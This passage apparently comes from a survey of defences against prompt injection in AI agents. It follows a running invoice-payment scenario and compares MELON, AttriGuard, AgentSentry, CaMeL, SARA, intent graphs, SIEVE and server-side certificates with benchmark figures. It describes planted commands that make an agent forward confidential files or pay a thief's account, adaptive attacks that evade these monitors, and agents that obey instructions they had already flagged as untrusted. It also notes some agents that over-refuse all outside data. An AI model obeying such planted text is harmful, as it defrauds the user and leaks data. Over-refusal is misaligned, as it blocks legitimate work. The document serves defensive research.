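The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that nobody had publicly described a real attack of this kind. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the technique works, but Choi said the companies had not told his team of any fix.

### Who may settle the question

The attacks in that study depend on a disguise, but run C doesn't need one. Random labels on data fields wouldn't help in run C, because the agent already tells the parts of the email apart.

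*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tests attacks much closer to run C. In its 90 cases, a vendor, buyer or software contributor tries to change the outcome of a task the agent is already doing. In one case, an agent has to refund a buyer for a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. The attacker can support the higher sum in several ways, such as inventing a rule about repair costs, warning that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback, or stating that $1,074.99 is the authorised total.

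Zhang and colleagues judge whether such text is an attack by whether its source has the authority to settle the point, not by its wording or relevance. The buyer may say why he wants a refund, but he has no authority over the amount, so his claim about the amount is an attack even if it contains no command.

The cases ran on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. A defence that detects and removes planted text cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4%. It was less effective against false statements about the current situation (12.1%) and about the meaning of what the agent had seen (9.5%). These figures may overstate the defence's effectiveness, since every request in the benchmark states which source settles the disputed point, guidance the Northgate employee did not give.

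The idea suggests that the company could improve the judge in run C by having it check whether the account number comes from a source entitled to supply one, as well as whether the payment serves the task. If company policy requires account numbers to come from the supplier register, the judge can detect that the payment breaks the rule. Someone then has to keep the register up to date.

Even this check can't catch a false number from an authorised source. Zhang and colleagues classify such a claim as misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect.

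*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also looks beyond the general purpose of a call. It predicts which tools the agent is likely to use next, and checks both the choice of tool and the parameters for signs that outside content has changed them. Run C would pass the check on the choice of tool, so the result would depend on the check of the account number.

### What the agent's written reasoning adds

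An agent's written reasoning sometimes reveals an attack. Chennabasappa and colleagues say that agents often state their motives openly, as in "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to." If the agent in run B wrote that it was forwarding the folder because of an instruction in the invoice, the judge would have a direct explanation of the call.

Writing out the reasoning can also make the agent safer. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples of safe behaviour, with and without reasoning about the user's task. Adding the reasoning reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, and the agent completed more of its ordinary tasks.

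In run C, however, the reasoning would be sincere but based on a false premise, like the coding agents' explanations in Choi and colleagues' attacks.

An agent may also act against its own reasoning. Among the attacks that still succeeded against RETA, He and colleagues found cases where the agent identified an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out. They suspect the training is partly responsible, because it never directly checked that each action followed from the reasoning before it. A judge that relied on the reasoning alone could approve such an action.

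Some RETA agents made the opposite mistake and refused to use any information from outside sources, even when the user's task required it. An accounts agent that did this might treat the account number on Northgate's genuine invoice as unsafe and never pay anyone.

How much a judge can learn from the reasoning also depends on when the agent makes up its mind. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured this by replaying AgentDojo runs up to the moment when the agent first read a planted instruction, then letting it continue several times from the same point. They calculated the share of the variation in outcomes that the situation had already settled:

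$$V = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that the agent obeys the instruction in situation $s$, and $\bar{y}$ is its average across all situations. If the agent always obeyed in some situations and never in others, $V$ would be 1, and the reasoning could not improve a prediction. If it obeyed half the time in every situation, $V$ would be 0.

For the model Qwen3-8B, $V$ was 0.91 with written reasoning off and 0.62 with it on, so with reasoning on, much more of the decision was still open after the agent had read the attack. On the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled about a third of what was still open, and the first 70% settled a little under two thirds. A judge that steps in early will miss some decisions because the agent hasn't made them yet.

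Reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3 but raised it for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made single tests less reliable, because two runs of the same task by a reasoning agent had different results up to 35% of the time.

Jia, Liu and colleagues then compared judge models with the best prediction that the unfinished reasoning allowed. GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-v4-flash without reasoning fell significantly short in all 15 comparisons. They could often tell that a situation was risky, but not whether the agent would follow the planted instruction in a given run. Stronger judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, fell short in only 3 of 18. The researchers told these judges what the planted instruction was, which a company's judge wouldn't know.

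A judge may also have no reasoning to read, or only an incomplete account. The researchers could not access Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning text. Jia, Liu and colleagues point out that even when the text is available, it may not reflect what drives the model's answer.

They therefore also tried a judge that looks at future actions instead of reasoning. The software simulates four continuations from the agent's current position, and the judge reads the user's request, the suspicious tool result and the calls the agent makes in each continuation. The judge is not told what the planted instruction was. With GPT-5 as the judge, this method never fell significantly short of the best possible prediction. It should work well on run B, where some of the simulated agents would forward the supplier folder. In run C, all four would probably pay the false account, which would look to the judge like paying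 Northgate's invoice.

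## Can an action be traced to the text that caused it?

A judge model can check whether an action seems to serve the request, but an attacker who knows this can make a harmful action look useful. Other defences look for what made the agent act. Some rerun the agent with part of its input changed and check whether it still makes the same tool call. Others record each value's provenance, meaning its source, and check it before a tool call goes ahead.

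### Masking the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's actions depend less on what its user asked for. If planted text has taken over, the agent should make much the same tool call even when nobody has given it a task. In symbols, a successful attack gives

$$P(A_{t+1} \mid T_u, A_{1:t}, O_{1:t}) \approx P(A_{t+1} \mid O_{1:t})$$

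where $A_{t+1}$ is the agent's next action, $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t}$ are the agent's earlier actions and $O_{1:t}$ are the tool results it has read. In an honest run, the left side should be much larger than the right. MELON tests for this at every step:

1. The agent reads its full context as usual and proposes a tool call.
2. The software gives the same model a masked context, without the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. This contains all the tool results so far and a neutral task such as "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them."
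3. The software saves any tool calls the model proposes in this masked run, but doesn't carry them out.
4. The software turns the agent's real call and the saved calls into short descriptions and measures how similar they are in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. If the real call scores above 0.8 against any saved call, the software stops the agent.

Run B shows why the software saves the calls. After opening the poisoned invoice, the agent pays Northgate before it forwards the supplier folder. The masked run has no request to complete, so the model may propose forwarding the folder as soon as it reads the invoice. When the real agent proposes the same call a step later, the software matches it to the saved call and stops it.

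On GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks in AgentDojo from 16.1% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of user tasks completed, from 69.1% to 58.8% under attack and from 80.4% to 68.0% without an attack. This is partly because an alarm ends the whole run, including the user's task. Each step needs one extra model call, which roughly doubles the cost, although the two calls can run at the same time.

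MELON raised false alarms on 9.28% of honest tasks. In all of these, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, not errors. A company that pays invoices might disagree, because an invoice is also an outsider's request for action. In run A, a masked model told to execute any instructions might read the invoice and propose paying Northgate. Because that proposal would match the agent's real call, MELON would stop an honest payment. It might also stop run C, but not because of the false account number.

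Zhu and colleagues also analysed 66 attacks that MELON missed. Nearly three quarters worked through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so MELON had no malicious tool call to compare. In another 15%, the agent reused information it already had, while the masked run fetched it again, so the calls didn't match.

They offer a mathematical guarantee for a version that averages the results of $n$ different neutral tasks. If the average similarity is $\mu_B$ in honest runs and the alarm threshold is $\theta$, the false alarm rate is at most

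$$e^{-2n(\theta-\mu_B)^2}$$

provided that $\mu_B$ is below $\theta$. A similar bound applies to missed attacks. With $n = 100$, $\mu_B = 0.3$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the bound is about 0.03%. But this calculation needs the neutral tasks to give independent results, and all of them send the same planted text to the same model. An injection that defeats one may well defeat the others. A hundred neutral tasks would also mean a hundred extra model calls at every step.

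### Weakening the outside text

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, do roughly the opposite. They keep the user's request, weaken the outside text's power to give orders, and check whether the proposed call disappears. Their measure for a tool call $c$ is its control effect:

$$CE_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the original text, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability that it would make the call if the same text could supply facts but not steer it. Suppose the agent in run B would forward the folder with probability 90% after reading the original invoice and 1% after reading a weakened version. The control effect is then $\ln 90$, or about 4.5. If weakening the invoice lowers the probability of paying Northgate only from 95% to 90%, the control effect for that payment is about 0.05.

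Commercial models usually don't output these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison with a single re-run. A model first rewrites each tool result, turning structured text such as code into plain sentences and putting anything addressed to the reader into the third person. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." A stronger setting also plays down claims that an action is necessary.

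The agent then chooses its next call again, using the user's request, the rewritten results and an exact copy of its own earlier actions. Without that copy, the re-run could diverge from the original over several steps and cause a false alarm. If the re-run contains the same call, AttriGuard allows the original call. If it contains the same tool with different arguments, a judge model decides whether the original call still serves the user's task. If the tool doesn't appear at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and warns the agent, which can then continue.

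In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, letting the agent work only from the rewritten text stopped every attack. However, the agent completed only 61.8% of honest tasks, compared with 70.6% with AttriGuard, because rewriting can lose details the agent needs.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard reduced the average success rate of four fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 16.9% to zero. The agent completed 52.3% of its tasks under attack, up from 42.7%, and 67.4% without an attack, up from 57.6%. Each run took about three times as long. These results exclude 62 of the benchmark's 944 attack cases because He and colleagues considered them outside the defence's purpose. In some of these cases, for example, the user had left the disputed decision to outside text.

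The evaluation also included attackers who knew how the defence worked and could revise an injection up to 200 times. On Gemini, these adaptive attacks succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases against AttriGuard and 82.0% against MELON, which had stopped every fixed attack in the same cases. An attacker might evade MELON by writing an instruction that makes sense only alongside the user's task, so that the masked run doesn't produce the matching call.

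### Finding the point of takeover

An agent may read a planted instruction and take several honest steps before obeying it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, look for the point at which the planted text takes control. Each time a tool returns a result, before the agent acts on it, their software considers four versions of the situation:

| | Original tool result | Cleaned tool result |
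|---|---|---|
| **User's request** | What the agent would do now | What it would do without the suspicious passages |
| **Probe** | What the text is trying to make the agent do | Whether that attempt disappears after cleaning |

The probe is a fixed question that replaces the user's request. It has the model look for text that tries to direct the agent and quote it exactly. Cleaning removes those quotations and leaves everything else. The main score compares the two cells in the top row:

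$$S^L = \hat{p}(a \mid \text{request, original}) - \hat{p}(a \mid \text{request, cleaned})$$

where $a$ is the call the agent is about to make and $\hat{p}$ is the share of re-runs that produce it. Zhang and colleagues used one re-run for each version, so a call that disappears after cleaning scores 1 and a call that survives scores 0. The software raises an alarm if the call disappears and the cleaning also removes the action that the probe had drawn out. Two further rules look for a gradual shift over three tool results and for an action that the probe had predicted earlier.

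In one example, a user asks an agent to arrange a lunch. A calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to an attacker and delete the sent message. The probe detects the instruction as soon as the agent reads the calendar. But the agent's next two calls, which look up a contact and create the lunch event, remain after cleaning, so $S^L$ is 0 and there is no alarm. When the agent then tries to read the unread email, that call disappears after cleaning, so $S^L$ rises to 1 and the software withholds the call. The agent finishes arranging the lunch using the cleaned calendar entry.

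In a test on office tasks, the agent completed 92.3% of its tasks under attack when it continued from the cleaned text, but only 55.4% when an alarm ended the run. No attack succeeded in either case.

Zhang and colleagues ran all three re-run defences on a newer version of AgentDojo, against three kinds of fixed attack. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack | Honest tasks interrupted |
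|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 0% |
| MELON | 1.0% | 30.3% | 56.7% | 23.7% |
| AttriGuard | 4.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 74.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% |

AgentSentry did best on every measure, but its designers ran the comparison. In that comparison, MELON's false alarm rate was more than twice the figure its designers had reported for the same model, and AttriGuard no longer stopped every attack. The attacks, the benchmark version and the details of each set-up differed, so the rankings may not hold elsewhere. Even zero successes in 949 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

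AgentSentry's extra runs increased the average number of model calls from 4.5 to 9.6 in attacked office tasks on Qwen3-Max, and from 4.5 to 8.0 in honest tasks. AttriGuard used 7.9 in the attacked tasks. (Four versions don't always mean four new runs, because the software can reuse a result when cleaning changes nothing.)

Slower attacks were harder to stop. Zhang and colleagues built 96 long tasks in which an injection took effect later, remained in the agent's memory or arrived in pieces. Eleven attacks succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 against AttriGuard. AgentSentry also interrupted 9 of 96 matching benign tasks.

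### False facts survive the re-run

AttriGuard and AgentSentry should both stop run B, because the agent forwards the supplier folder only when the invoice contains a planted order. Run C may contain no order to weaken or remove. If the outsider only claims in the email that Northgate has a new account number, AttriGuard's rewritten version keeps that claim, and the agent still pays the false account. AgentSentry likewise doesn't treat a factual claim as an attempt to control the agent, so its cleaning step leaves the email unchanged.

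The paper's own adaptive tests confirm this weakness. AgentSentry stopped 17 of the 19 attacks that worked on the undefended agent. The other two presented a false recipient as ordinary information, much as the email in run C presents a false account.

He et al. explicitly exclude cases where the user lets text that an attacker can change fully determine a critical argument. Run C appears to be one of these, since the employee left the agent to find the account number in the mailbox. But the employee never said the agent could take the number from any email, so the exclusion may not fully apply.

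A different re-run, in which the software deletes the email and runs the agent again, could trace the payment in run C to the email. Without the email, the agent would pay the account on the genuine invoice. But deleting an honest notice that Northgate had changed banks would have the same effect. The test would show which text determined the account number, but not whether that text was true.

### Labels that follow the data

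A defence that tracks provenance can identify the email as the source of the account number without running the agent again. The defence labels each piece of data when it arrives and keeps the label attached as the agent copies or combines the data. Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and two systems from 2025 apply it to agents.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that separates planning from reading. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes the steps as a small program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts the values the program needs. The software records where each value came from and checks it against a security policy before making a tool call. In run B, the plan would contain a search, an attachment and a payment.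 The order to forward the folder couldn't add a fourth step, because the planning model never reads the invoice.

FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses two kinds of label. An integrity label shows whether a value can be trusted, and a confidentiality label limits who may receive it. If the agent computes a value $v$ from inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the labels combine as follows:

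$$\text{trusted}(v) = \text{trusted}(x_1) \land \text{trusted}(x_2)$$

$$\text{readers}(v) = \text{readers}(x_1) \cap \text{readers}(x_2)$$

The result is trusted only if both inputs are trusted, and only people allowed to read both inputs may read it. A summary of a confidential supplier list and a public web page is therefore both confidential and untrusted. A confidentiality policy would stop run B even if the agent planned to forward the folder, because the outsider isn't allowed to read it.

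For payments, the company could forbid untrusted values in sensitive arguments, such as the receiving account. This rule would stop the theft in run C, where the false account number came from an outsider's email. But it would also stop run A, the payment the employee wanted, because the correct account number came from an invoice that an outsider wrote.

Tests of CaMeL suggest that this kind of strictness makes an agent slower and less able to complete honest tasks. When He and colleagues tested it alongside AttriGuard, no fixed attack succeeded, but on Gemini the agent completed only 38.0% of its honest tasks, compared with 57.6% without a defence. The average run under attack took 165 seconds instead of 11. Part of the problem is that CaMeL plans before reading anything, which makes it hard to adapt when a document changes what the task requires.

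The company could relax the rule to allow account numbers only from Northgate's known email address or a supplier register. Or it could let the agent prepare the payment and have an employee confirm any number that came from an email. The label would show the employee exactly which message to check.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes a similar distinction for permissions. The agent may use outside text to plan, but that text can't authorize an action. On that view, the company can learn from the email in run C that Northgate may have changed banks, but someone other than the sender has to approve the new account.

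### Learning where values normally come from

A company could avoid writing all these rules by hand if software learned them from honest runs. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, take this approach. (Their system is unrelated to AgentSentry, despite the name.) For every argument in a tool call, the agent reports which sources it used and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. These reports form a graph that connects the user's request, the tool results and the agent's calls. A proposed action then goes through up to three checks:

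1. A classifier compares the action's place in the graph with earlier honest and malicious runs. It considers, for example, which calls came before and how many sensitive arguments came from untrusted sources. It can allow the action, block it or pass it on as ambiguous.
2. For ambiguous actions, the software checks whether each recipient, account number or similar value appears in a list from earlier honest runs and came from a trusted source this time.
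3. If that doesn't settle the matter, a judge model reads the user's request and short extracts from the untrusted sources, and decides whether to allow the action.

Checking a value's source as well as the value helps when the same value can appear in both legitimate and malicious actions. In one benchmark, some users ask an agent to email a woman called Lily, while some attacks trick the agent into emailing her when the user only wanted to delete a calendar event. A list of approved addresses has to allow both emails or block both. In the attack cases, Agent-Sentry detects that the address came from an untrusted tool result and sends the case to the judge, which can determine that the user never asked for an email.

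Sequeira and colleagues report that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of honest runs on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. However, they fitted its rules and list of known values to the same runs they tested it on. On runs they hadn't used for fitting, it blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of honest runs.

They also built a larger dataset of 5,380 runs, on which a version with a machine-learned classifier blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of honest runs. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge. But when they trained the same version on that dataset and tested it on the public benchmarks, it allowed 64.4% of honest runs. One reason is that users in the larger dataset often typed at least one sensitive value themselves, whereas users in the public benchmarks made requests such as "pay the bill" and left the details to a file.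 The Northgate employee's request also leaves the details to a file.

Agent-Sentry would probably block run B, where the outside address comes from an invoice and the employee asked only for a payment. It is less clear whether it would block run C. Sequeira and colleagues discuss a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a text file that contains an unfamiliar account number. The judge should allow the payment if the number appears as an ordinary detail of the bill, and block it if the number appears in an added command such as "use this account instead." They acknowledge that a realistic fake invoice could pass this check. The outcome in run C may therefore depend on how the thief words the email, and a payment to an honest supplier who writes "please use our new account" could be blocked.

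The system is also not meant to handle attacks that change only the agent's written answer, attempts to manipulate the model directly through its user's prompt, or ambiguous requests, such as an order to pay a bill when there are several invoices. The last exclusion probably covers the case where the accounts agent overreaches by also paying two older Northgate invoices.

The agent also has to report its own sources, and a hijacked agent may report them wrongly. The software checks some of these claims by searching the original text, so it would detect an account number that the agent attributed to the employee but that appeared only in an email. Sequeira and colleagues say these checks reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, and suggest that a separate model could track the sources instead.

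### A payment with no agent behind it

These defences all check tool calls before they leave the agent's software. In run D, the thief sends the payment order directly to the bank with the stolen token, so the defences have no tool call to check.

The company can still tell runs C and D apart afterwards by comparing the bank's payments with the agent's trace. The payment in run C has a matching tool call and a source for the account number, while the payment in run D has neither. The company could then cancel the stolen token instead of searching the mailbox for planted text. The comparison works only if the company keeps the trace where the thief can't add a false entry.

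## Can an agent's permissions be limited to its current task?

The accounts agent's bank token lets it pay anyone, because the company will want it to pay many suppliers over a year. An employee who types "Pay this month's invoice from Northgate Supplies" authorises only one payment. If software could turn that request into a temporary limit on the agent's actions, the agent could keep its token and still be unable to forward the supplier folder.

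Zhu and Wang state the basic condition for such a limit as

$$P_{\text{session}}(u) \preceq P_{\text{static}}(a)$$

Here $P_{\text{static}}(a)$ is what the credentials of agent $a$ allow in general, $P_{\text{session}}(u)$ is what the agent may do for request $u$, and $\preceq$ means "no more permissive than". Because this limit can only remove permissions, an agent whose limit the software writes badly may get more authority than the employee meant to give, but never more than the token already allowed.

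### Facts may come in, but authority may not

Permissions limited to a task can't list every detail in advance. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to get the file's identifier from a search result, which might also contain a request to send a copy to someone else. Using the identifier fills in a detail of the user's task, but sending the extra copy would add a recipient the user didn't name.

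The paper separates these cases using the principle of authority non-escalation. What an agent reads while working may supply the objects, identifiers and facts a task needs, but it can't by itself add operations, targets, recipients, permissions or outside effects that the user didn't authorise.

The paper applies the principle in a system called SARA. Before the agent starts, a model turns the request into a contract that lists the permitted effects, the operations, what or whom they may affect, and any arguments the user supplied. For Northgate, the contract would permit a payment for this month's invoice but contain no account number, because the employee didn't give one.

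As the agent works, a model reads each tool result without seeing the user's request and looks for text that proposes an action. It records the proposed tool and arguments but doesn't decide whether the proposal is malicious. Once it has found such text, any call with a real outside effect has to pass three tests:

- **Goal:** the operation and its target fall within the contract.
- **Chain:** the things the call depends on come from earlier, successful steps of the task.
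- **Arguments:** each argument comes from the request, from those earlier steps, or from a harmless default.

If a proposed action's argument, such as an address, comes from outside text, it can't become acceptable just because it appears again in a later search result. Otherwise, an attacker could get an address accepted by planting it in two places.

SARA should stop run B, because forwarding a folder is outside the contract. Invoices are harder to handle. A genuine invoice also proposes an action, so SARA may record Northgate's real account number as an outsider's proposal. A model then has to decide whether "pay this month's invoice" is enough to support that number. But if the email in run C only states that the account has changed, SARA would treat that as an ordinary fact found during an authorised search. The rules could therefore be stricter with the genuine number than with the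 false one. The paper doesn't claim to solve this problem, and it excludes attacks that work purely through the data a task depends on.

The argument test helps stop even ordinary planted commands. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 0.06% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against the full system, and 2.49% succeeded when the argument test could no longer block a call. The attacks that succeeded without this block kept to the general direction of the task but changed a detail such as the recipient.

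### A graph of the payment

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, turns the request into something that ordinary code can check. An intent graph is

$$G = (V, E, \Lambda, \Pi, R)$$

where $V$ is a set of goals and $E$ records which goals must come before others. $\Lambda$ gives the tools allowed for each goal, $\Pi$ gives the conditions that a call's arguments must meet, and $R$ says whether the agent may repeat the goal or do it only once. A graph for the Northgate request might look like this:

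| Goal | Must come after | Allowed tools | Conditions on arguments | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice | Nothing | Search mail, open attachment | The search mentions "Northgate" | Yes |
| Pay the invoice | Find the invoice | Send payment | None | No |

A language model writes the graph once, before the agent reads any outside text. The model's only input is the request, the agent's standing instructions and the list of available tools, so a command planted in outside text can't add a goal. The model may restrict an argument only to values that the request determines, which is why the payment has no condition on the account.

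Code then checks each tool call in turn:

1. If no goal that is ready to start allows the tool, the code blocks the call.
2. If the arguments break the goal's conditions, the code flags the call.
3. If the call would unlock a step with administrative powers, the code blocks it.
4. If the call reuses text from a call that failed a check in the last 30 seconds, the code flags it.

In run B, the agent's attempt to forward the folder fails at step 1. Run C passes every step because the graph allows a payment to any account. Whether the graph blocks an overreach depends on the last column of the table. A graph that permits only one payment would stop the agent from also paying the two older Northgate invoices, but the software in Shavit's tests treated every goal as repeatable, so it would have allowed those payments.

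Requiring the account to appear in the supplier register would stop run C. But neither the request nor the list of tools mentions such a policy, so the model that writes the graph has no basis for adding this requirement. In Shavit's tests, the arguments were unrestricted for 61% of goals.

### What each restriction costs

Shavit, of the security company Silverfort, replayed recorded AgentDojo runs in which an older version of GPT-4o had encountered planted commands. The full graph reduced attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%. An attack counted as stopped if the code caught its first malicious call. But the code also flagged at least one call in 40% of legitimate tasks.

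The next table instead counts the first harmful step, ignoring harmless earlier steps such as searching the user's own mail. A task is blocked if the code refused at least one of its calls, and flagged if the code refused at least one call or marked one for review.

| Restrictions | Attack success | Honest tasks flagged | Honest tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
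| List of tools, conditions on arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Full graph, including the order of goals | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| List of tools, conditions on arguments, private look-ups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The list of tools provides most of the protection. Requiring a set order adds a little more and nearly doubles the number of blocked tasks, because honest agents often work in a different order from the one the model expected. Exempting look-ups of the user's own data costs nothing in security at the harmful step, since an attacker gains nothing until the agent sends or changes something. The exemption can't cover fetching a web page, because the address itself can carry data out. (An attack that leaks data through a supposedly private look-up would get past this exemption.)

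Some false alarms are hard to avoid. In at least 15% of legitimate tasks, the agent needed a tool that the model had left off the list.

Shavit also had a reasoning model review the flagged calls. The model was given the request, the graph and the agent's calls, but not the tool results, so planted text could reach it only if the agent copied it into an argument. When private look-ups were exempt and calls did not have to follow a fixed order, the model released 7 of 28 honest calls and none of 226 harmful ones. This reduced the share of honest tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1%. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

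A simpler defence did nearly as well. AgentDojo's tool filter, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, let 6.5% of attacks succeed without reducing the number of honest tasks completed. Shavit doesn't claim that the graph is better. A replay can't show whether a live agent would get around a block or finish an honest task another way. In a small live trial, a GPT-5.2 agent followed none of 20 planted commands even without a defence, so the figures mainly apply to older agents. Shavit didn't test attacks designed to beat the code or the reviewing model.

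### A new person with a new request

A limit based on the current request is weak against someone who takes over the session and makes their own requests. Shavit tested this separately by combining AgentDojo tasks into long sessions for 12 invented users, each with a typical mix of work. In a takeover, another user's tasks began partway through a session. In a drift, the tasks changed gradually. In a hijacking, planted text caused malicious calls in an otherwise normal session.

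The table shows the share of attack calls each detector caught when allowed to flag 5% of honest calls, so a detector that caught 5% of attacks did no better than chance.

| Detector | Takeover | Drift | Hijacked calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent graph | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |
| Profile of the current session | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Profile of the user's earlier sessions | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |

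The intent graph was useless for detecting takeover and drift because the software creates a new graph for each request. If an intruder asks the agent to export the customer list, that becomes the authorised task. Adding the graph's scores to the profile of earlier sessions made that profile worse at detecting both.

Shavit suggests tying the limit to a person's standing role instead of the current request, but hasn't tested it. Copty and colleagues built roughly that kind of limit with intent profiles based on company policy and an agent's job.

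### Sending only the doubtful cases to a model

SIEVE, the system that Liang and colleagues propose, also starts with a graph, but a departure from it doesn't automatically mean a refusal. For each argument, the graph records one of three kinds of expected source:

- **Literal:** a value in the user's request, such as a payment of $50.
- **Field:** a named field in an earlier tool's result, such as the account number in a structured record.
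- **Output:** something in an earlier tool's result that code can't pick out, usually because the result is free text.

If a call matches exactly one goal that is ready to start, and every argument equals the expected value, the software allows the call without using a model. All other calls go to a model, including those that depend on free text.

Whether code can check the payment therefore depends on the format of Northgate's invoice. If the invoice is an ordinary letter, its account number is an output, and code can't approve even the honest payment in run A. If it is an electronic invoice with a fixed field for the account, code can approve run A and detect that the number in run C doesn't match.

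A mismatch still only sends the payment to the model, which scores how far the agent needs the call to complete the task. The software combines this with three cheaper signals:

$$S = 0.1\,S_{\text{relevance}} + 0.7\,S_{\text{need}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{source}} + 0.1\,(1 - S_{\text{risk}})$$

Each signal runs from 0 to 1. $S_{\text{relevance}}$ compares the wording of the agent's justification with the request, $S_{\text{source}}$ is a rating of the source's reliability, and $S_{\text{risk}}$ depends on the tool. The software approves the call if $S$ is at least 0.8, blocks it if $S$ is 0.5 or less, and otherwise asks the user.

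Money transfers have the maximum risk of 1, so the last term contributes nothing. Suppose the payment in run C has a relevance of 0.8 and a source rating of 0.5, which together add 0.13. The software then approves the payment if the model scores the need for it at about 0.96 or more, and asks the employee if the score is between about 0.53 and 0.96. A model that treats the email as genuine could easily give a very high score, because the invoice can't be settled without a payment.

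Because SIEVE checks the easy cases with code, it made 43% fewer model checks than a version that sent every monitored action to the model. It also took 24.5% less time on honest tasks and completed just as many of them.

Liang and colleagues also tested SIEVE on AgentLure, a benchmark whose attacks often pass as legitimate information for the task. SIEVE reduced the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.9%. When an attacking model could read SIEVE's scoring rules and rewrite each attack once, the rate rose to 7.5%. An attacker who could keep revising might succeed more often.

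All 19 attacks that succeeded in the main test had the same cause. The user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as a calendar entry, and the attacker had replaced the entire instruction. Nothing genuine remained to compare it with, so no check of the trace could detect the attack. Run C is slightly easier because the real invoice is still in the mailbox, so a careful judge could at least notice that the account numbers differ.

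### Certificates that the server enforces

Software around the agent enforces the limits described so far. Zhu and Wang instead enforce limits on the server that receives the agent's calls. The server turns the user's request into a short-lived intent certificate, which lists the permitted kinds of action, the records they may touch and the largest effect they may have. The certificate also names the user, the agent and the key needed to use it.

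The server then hides any tool the request doesn't justify and checks every call against the certificate. It can execute the call, prepare a draft for someone to approve, ask for confirmation or more information, or refuse. Only a message from the authenticated user can create a certificate.

This arrangement could also help with run D. If the bank demanded a certificate for every payment, a thief with a stolen token would also have to make a request that the server accepted as the employee's. If the company ran the checks on its own server instead, the thief could avoid them by sending the order straight to the bank.

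Vague requests are a problem for any of these systems because the software has to guess what the user meant. Zhu and Wang's rule is that uncertainty may never widen the agent's permissions. The server allows only drafts or previews when the software is moderately uncertain about a request, and asks for clarification when it is more uncertain.

Plans can also change once the agent has read something. In Zhu and Wang's example, a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks. The server first issues a certificate for searching, then issues one for deleting the chosen record only after the user has picked it. For Northgate, one certificate could let the agent find the invoice, and a later one could permit a payment of €4,180 to a named account. The employee would then approve the account number, but an employee in a hurry might approve the thief's account by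 mistake.

SIEVE allows a single graph to change, but only after the model or the user has approved the new step. SARA does not fix the order of steps, and its contract limits only what the steps may achieve.

Zhu and Wang's tests show that precise limits are hard to write. They had three open-weight models interpret invented requests. The models correctly identified the kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but identified the records it should cover in only 18% to 58%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution, and the server has to overrule those decisions.

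In 198 full trials with malicious or ambiguous tasks, the server completed no unsafe action, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts. In 24 of those, the agent had increased an amount and the certificate had no adequate limit on it. A draft does no damage until someone approves it, but it takes a reviewer's time and may mislead them.

The certificates may not be the reason that no unsafe actions were completed. The server already used drafts for risky actions, and in separate scripted tests it completed no unsafe actions even without certificates. Zhu and Wang, who work at the company Accentrust, ran no comparison without certificates in the trials with real models.

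### How much honest work gets through?

| System | Test | Attack success, without → with | Honest tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 0.06% | 72.5% → 66.7% |
| SARA | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% → 0.17% | 65.0% → 56.0% |
| SIEVE | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% → 0.34% | 89.7% → 87.6% |
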